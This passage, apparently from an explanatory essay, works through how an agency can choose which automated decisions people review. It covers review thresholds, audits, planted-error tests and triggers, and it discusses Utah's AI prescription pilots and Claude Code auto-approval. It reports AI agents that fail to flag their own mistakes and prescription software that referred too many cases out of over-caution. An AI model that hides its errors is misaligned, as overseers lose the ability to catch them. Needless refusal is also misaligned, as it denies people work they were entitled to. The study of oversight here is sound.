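| Refusal | 2,000 | 500 | 1.2% |
| Approval | 500 | 2,000 | 11.4% |

An officer should therefore check a refusal even when the system is 98 per cent likely to be right, but check an approval only if there is at least a one-in-nine chance that it is wrong. Whether a false refusal is four times as bad as a false approval is a political judgement, which the agency has to state before it can use the formula.

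### The riskiest tenth

In the earlier, simpler case, the agency just wants as few errors as possible. If the 10 per cent of claims with the highest risk scores contain 60 per cent of the errors, that group has 12,000 errors among 100,000 claims, so p averages 12 per cent.

If officers review only these claims, they correct 4,800 errors and miss 7,200. They also wrongly change 1 per cent of the 88,000 correct decisions, which adds 880 errors. Including the 8,000 errors in the claims nobody reviews, the total is 16,080.

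| Claims reviewed | Errors corrected | Errors created | Errors remaining | Officers' time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 20,000 | 0 hours |
| Riskiest 10% | 4,800 | 880 | 16,080 | about 8,300 hours |
| All | 8,000 | 9,800 | 21,800 | about 83,000 hours |

Reviewing the other 900,000 claims as well would correct 3,200 more errors but create 8,920.

The result depends on how well the score identifies wrong claims. If it were no better than chance, the selected claims would contain only 2,000 errors, and reviewing them would raise the total to 20,180. The agency should therefore test the score on audited claims before relying on it, and check that about 12 in 100 claims with a stated risk of 12 per cent are wrong.

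The officers may also behave differently with these claims. About one in eight contains an error, instead of one in fifty, which should keep the officers more alert. But they know the system has marked all of them as suspicious, and may start to see faults in good decisions. If o rises above about 5.5 per cent, the review does more harm than good.

### Learning when to ask for help

The idea of sending doubtful cases to a person is much older than current AI. C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that read printed characters, analysed it mathematically in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). Under Chow's rule, a machine should reject a character instead of classifying it when its best guess is too likely to be wrong, given how bad an error is compared with a rejection.

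If officers are perfect, with d at 100 per cent and o at zero, the agency's rule becomes Chow's and the threshold is c ÷ L. With a cost of 5 and a loss of 500, the agency would then send officers every claim with more than a 1 per cent chance of error, instead of 4.9 per cent. An agency that assumes its reviewers are always right will therefore send them too many cases.

Human reviewers are better at some cases than at others. In *Predict Responsibly* (2018), David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel propose "learning to defer", which trains the system on people's past decisions as well as on the right answers, so that it can pass a case to a person when the person is likely to do better.

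Suppose two claims each have a 10 per cent chance of error, and an error again costs 500. The first depends on a smudged rent figure, and officers who look at the scan correct 90 per cent of such mistakes. Reviewing it has an expected benefit of 45 and an expected cost of 9.5. The second depends on a forecast of the claimant's earnings, and officers correct only 10 per cent of those mistakes. Reviewing it has an expected benefit of only 5 at the same expected cost, so the agency should not send it to an officer, even though it is as likely as the first to contain an error.

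Learning to defer needs records of many cases in which the agency knows both what officers decided and what was right. Those records go out of date when staff leave or their workload changes.

### Errors with a low risk score

The 8,000 errors outside the riskiest tenth could all come from the fault with four-weekly pay. The software shows no sign of uncertainty when it makes that mistake, so a score based on its confidence would rate those claims as safe. A score trained on past corrections would have the same weakness, because officers can't correct mistakes in claims they never receive.

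AI agents have a similar problem. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. A deviation was flagged in only 31 per cent of them, but in 72 per cent the record contained evidence of the mistake before the run failed, such as a message that contradicted an agent's assumption. A language model annotated the runs. The sample also excludes runs in which a warning led to a repair, so the share of all mistakes that are flagged is probably higher than 31 per cent. Still, a rule triggered only when such systems report trouble would have missed most of these failures.

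The agency therefore has to audit a random sample of the claims its rule does not select. A sample of 2,000 should contain about 18 errors. If all 18 involve people paid every four weeks, auditors who check the payslips will soon see the pattern.

### Disability awards in the United States

In the United States, state agencies decide most new claims for disability benefits, and federal law requires the Social Security Administration to review at least half of their awards before paying them. A statistical model picks out the awards most likely to be wrong. State examiners rather than software make the original decisions, but overseers of automated systems also have to choose which decisions to check.

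Reviewers send back only a small share of these awards, but a mistaken award can cost the government money for decades. In the early 2010s, Social Security told Congress that the reviews saved roughly $11 in lifetime benefits and health costs for every $1 spent on them.

That return is an average. Reviews of awards with a high risk of error probably return much more than $11, and reviews of those near the bottom of the selected half much less. A fixed quota of 50 per cent may therefore include some reviews that cost more than they save, or leave out some that would pay for themselves. The figure also measures savings to the government, not how often a reviewer wrongly stopped an award to a disabled person, which is the loss M in the agency's formula.

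The requirement covers awards and not refusals. A claimant who has been wrongly refused has to appeal.

### Reviewing only one kind of outcome

Many benefits agencies would prefer the opposite arrangement, where software can approve a claim by itself but only a person can refuse one. Finnish Customs normally handles declarations this way.

Suppose the imaginary agency's 20,000 errors are 10,000 false refusals among 300,000 refusals and 10,000 false approvals among 700,000 approvals. If officers review every refusal, they correct 4,000 false refusals but turn 2,900 correct refusals into false approvals, so total errors fall only to 18,900. But if a false refusal does 2,000 worth of harm and a false approval 500, the corrections prevent 8 million worth of harm, while the new errors add 1.45 million and the officers' time costs 1.5 million, so the review is well worth having even though it barely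 changes the error rate.

When officers review only refusals, nobody checks the approvals. The officers will therefore never see the four-weekly pay fault, which causes wrong approvals. Retraining the software on their corrections would also make it more lenient, whether or not it was too strict, because those corrections can only change refusals to approvals.

### Utah's prescription renewals

In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which AI software from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. The software may not start a new prescription, change a treatment or renew a controlled drug. The patient photographs the old label and answers questions about symptoms, side effects and other medicines. The software then approves the renewal or passes the case to a doctor.

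The state planned from the start to reduce the doctors' role. The contract, which the parties signed in October 2025, appears under the title Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). A newer pilot by Nolla Health, whose software prescribes eight acne creams and gels, has similar stages, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026):

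| Doctors' role | Doctronic | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|
| Check every prescription before it goes out | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Check every prescription afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients |
| Check a monthly sample | 5–10% | At least 10% |

Press accounts of the Doctronic stages differ. Fortune (2026) reported that doctors would check the first 250 renewals in each category of medication. That would be a much stricter test than the one in the contract, which covers 250 patients in total.

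If each patient renewed one drug, 250 patients would give an average of just over one renewal per drug. By the rule of three, 250 flawless results would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to 1.2 per cent. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fortune that tens of thousands of patients might use the system in its first year. Among 20,000 patients, a 1.2 per cent failure rate would affect 240. After 1,250 flawless results, the upper bound would fall to 0.24 per cent, or 48 patients, so the checks in the middle stage matter a great deal.

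Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. In the rest, the doctor wanted more information, and a second doctor looked at the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97 per cent of cases. The software referred the other 28 per cent of requests to a doctor, and doctors considered 31 per cent of those referrals too cautious.

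The 97 per cent agreement rate is less reassuring than it looks because only cases in which the first doctor had doubts went to a second. The second review could therefore raise the rate but never lower it, and could not find a renewal that the first doctor had wrongly accepted. The doctors also worked for Doctronic and judged the information its software had gathered. The state has started an independent review, which could produce better evidence by giving doctors a random sample of cases without the software's answer.

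About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that neither the company nor the public had told it of any serious safety incident. Outside testers had found weaknesses that people could exploit, and the state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. Seven months in, doctors were still checking every renewal before it went out, according to Fierce Healthcare.

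Once that stage ends, the software in Doctronic's pilot will issue approvals without prior review, and doctors will handle the cases it does not approve. The same division at a benefits agency would have people check for the worst mistakes, which are wrongful denials. With medicines, the most dangerous mistake may well be an approval, such as renewing a drug that has begun to harm the patient. Pharmacists provide some protection, because the contract requires Doctronic to label the software's renewals and lets pharmacists refer any of them to a doctor.

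Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more of the cases that doctors thought it had been too cautious in referring to them. That could help patients, but the good results so far come from cases the software approved under its old settings. The newly approved cases would be harder, and doctors should check them in advance, as they did for the first 250 patients. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the legal scholar Michelle Mello has warned of this kind of "scope creep", in which a company changes a tool after its adoption with less scrutiny than the tool first received.

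The contract also sets no result that Doctronic must achieve before doctors step back. It lists measures, such as how often doctors agree with the software, but the stages end after a certain number of patients. The state can cancel the contract at any time and for any reason, but it is not required to do so when results are poor.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and called for the pilot's suspension. The state refused, though it later removed two drugs from the list and set up a joint working group with the board. The state's later pilots have stronger controls. A doctor chosen by the board will oversee the reviews of Nolla's prescriptions, and two other companies need written approval before they reduce human oversight, as HealthDay reports. The state has also brought in outside evaluators, according to *Utah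 launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026).

### Users who stop approving each step

People also loosen oversight on their own, without any contract. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, analysed use of its coding agent, Claude Code. Users can approve the agent's actions one at a time or let it proceed automatically. New users chose full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while those who had used the agent for about 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent.

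Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic explains that as users gain experience, they move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. This makes sense, since someone who approves every action has less need to interrupt.

However, the data do not show whether the experienced users caught as many mistakes. People who had bad experiences with the agent may have stopped using it before their 750th session, so those who remained could have been more trusting, or had easier work, from the start. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that people can safely give its agent more freedom.

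The experienced developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues did some of their oversight before the agent started, by restricting what it could do and working out a plan with it. They also watched it work and reviewed the result. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, so other workplaces may differ.

Jarmak recommends giving agents more authority one class of action at a time, without treating success in one class as evidence about another. Some actions should always need approval. By this standard, correcting 1,000 spelling mistakes would not justify letting a coding agent delete a database, nor would good results with allergy tablets justify fewer checks on blood thinners, which are also on Doctronic's list.

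### Testing reviewers with planted errors

The agency needs to know d and o to apply its review rule, and both may change over time. It can measure d by mixing invented claims that contain deliberate errors with real ones. Airport security services similarly test screeners by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real luggage.

About five officers review the riskiest tenth of the agency's claims, some 19,000 claims each per year. If the agency plants 100 errors among each officer's claims over the year, it can estimate her detection rate to within about 10 percentage points. Reviewing the planted errors takes her about eight hours, and they are so few compared with the real ones that they hardly change how often she encounters an error.

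To measure o, auditors can reopen a random sample of the decisions that officers changed, along with some they left unchanged, and decide them again. The agency doesn't need invented claims for this.

Planted errors test officers only on the kinds of mistake that somebody thought to plant. Misread rents are easy to invent, but nobody will plant the four-weekly pay fault before it has been discovered. The agency should therefore copy errors from its latest audits and appeals. It should also tell officers that the tests exist and use the results mainly to improve screens and workloads. Officers who fear punishment for a missed error may override everything that looks odd, which would raise both d and o.

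The same tests can show whether an officer's decision has any effect. Jarmak distinguishes an advisory review, where a person can record a rejection but the action still goes ahead, from an effective gate, where a rejection stops the action. When an officer rejects a planted claim, the agency should check that the payment system would have held the money.

### Deciding in advance when to tighten

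A measurement is useful only if somebody acts on it. In the Washington Post's tests, most of its podcast scripts failed, but the newspaper launched the podcast anyway. Managers can respond to a bad result more easily if they agree on the response before they know the result and who will be embarrassed by it.

The imaginary agency could write down triggers like these:

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
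| Auditors find 10 or more errors in a week's 200 random claims | The system's owner investigates at once and holds any class of claims that shares the fault |
| The weekly refusal rate moves more than 1 percentage point from its usual level | Officers check 100 random refusals before any more letters go out |
| An officer catches fewer than 30 of 100 planted errors | Her manager reviews her workload, screen and training, and auditors recheck some of her decisions |
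| The system wrongly refuses a dying claimant | The system stops deciding such claims until the committee has approved a repair |
| The supplier updates the software, or the law changes | Officers approve the first 1,000 affected claims before they take effect |

Oversight should be tightened quickly and loosened slowly, because missing a real problem does much more harm than reacting to a false alarm. If the agency holds a day's 1,200 refusals over a false alarm, officers spend about 100 hours checking them. If it ignores a real doubling of the error rate, it makes about 385 more wrong decisions every week.

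The agency should loosen oversight for one class of claims at a time, and only after a random audit shows that the whole confidence interval for that class's error rate lies below the agency's limit. A few months without reported problems is not enough evidence. A committee should approve each change, and the managers who benefit from faster decisions should not be able to change the limit themselves.

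The agency also needs people who can take over. Checking 1,200 refusals a day requires about 13 officers, but the agency has only five on selective review. If it has trained no others, the system's owner may hesitate to stop the system even when a trigger for doing so is met.

### A combined design for the agency

The agency can now combine all five degrees of oversight. It requires an officer to approve each decision about a dying claimant (10,000 claims a year in this example). For other claims, it uses the review rule with separate thresholds for refusals and approvals, which selects 100,000 claims.

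| Degree of oversight | What people do | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| System approval | A committee tests and authorises the system, its rules and its limits, and approves major changes | Varies with the number of changes |
| Per-case approval | Officers spend half an hour on each of 10,000 claims from dying people | 5,000 |
| Selective review | Officers spend five minutes on each of 100,000 risky claims, including a few planted ones | 8,300 |
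| Sampling audit | Auditors decide 200 random claims a week afresh, most of which no officer has seen | 5,200 |
| Aggregate oversight | Two analysts watch refusals, appeals and audit results by region and group | 3,200 |

These measures take about 22,000 hours. Adding 30,000 hours for explaining refusals would bring the total to about 52,000, far below the 83,000 hours it takes to approve every claim. The staff who explain refusals would have to know how to decide claims, so they could also help on days when the owner stops part of the system. If the law requires a person to consider every refusal, selective review would grow to at least 300,000 claims and 25,000 hours.

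Suppose the 100,000 selected claims again contain 60 per cent of the errors. Selective review then reduces total errors from 20,000 to 16,080. The audits uncover the four-weekly pay fault, and repairing it removes another 8,000, leaving 8,080. The repair prevents about twice as many errors as the officers do, but it does not correct isolated mistakes such as misread rents, which still need an officer or an appeal.

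After the repair, the system's error rate fell from 2 per cent to 1.2 per cent, so the old risk scores are no longer accurate. The agency should audit a new sample, recalculate each claim's risk and apply the review rule again.
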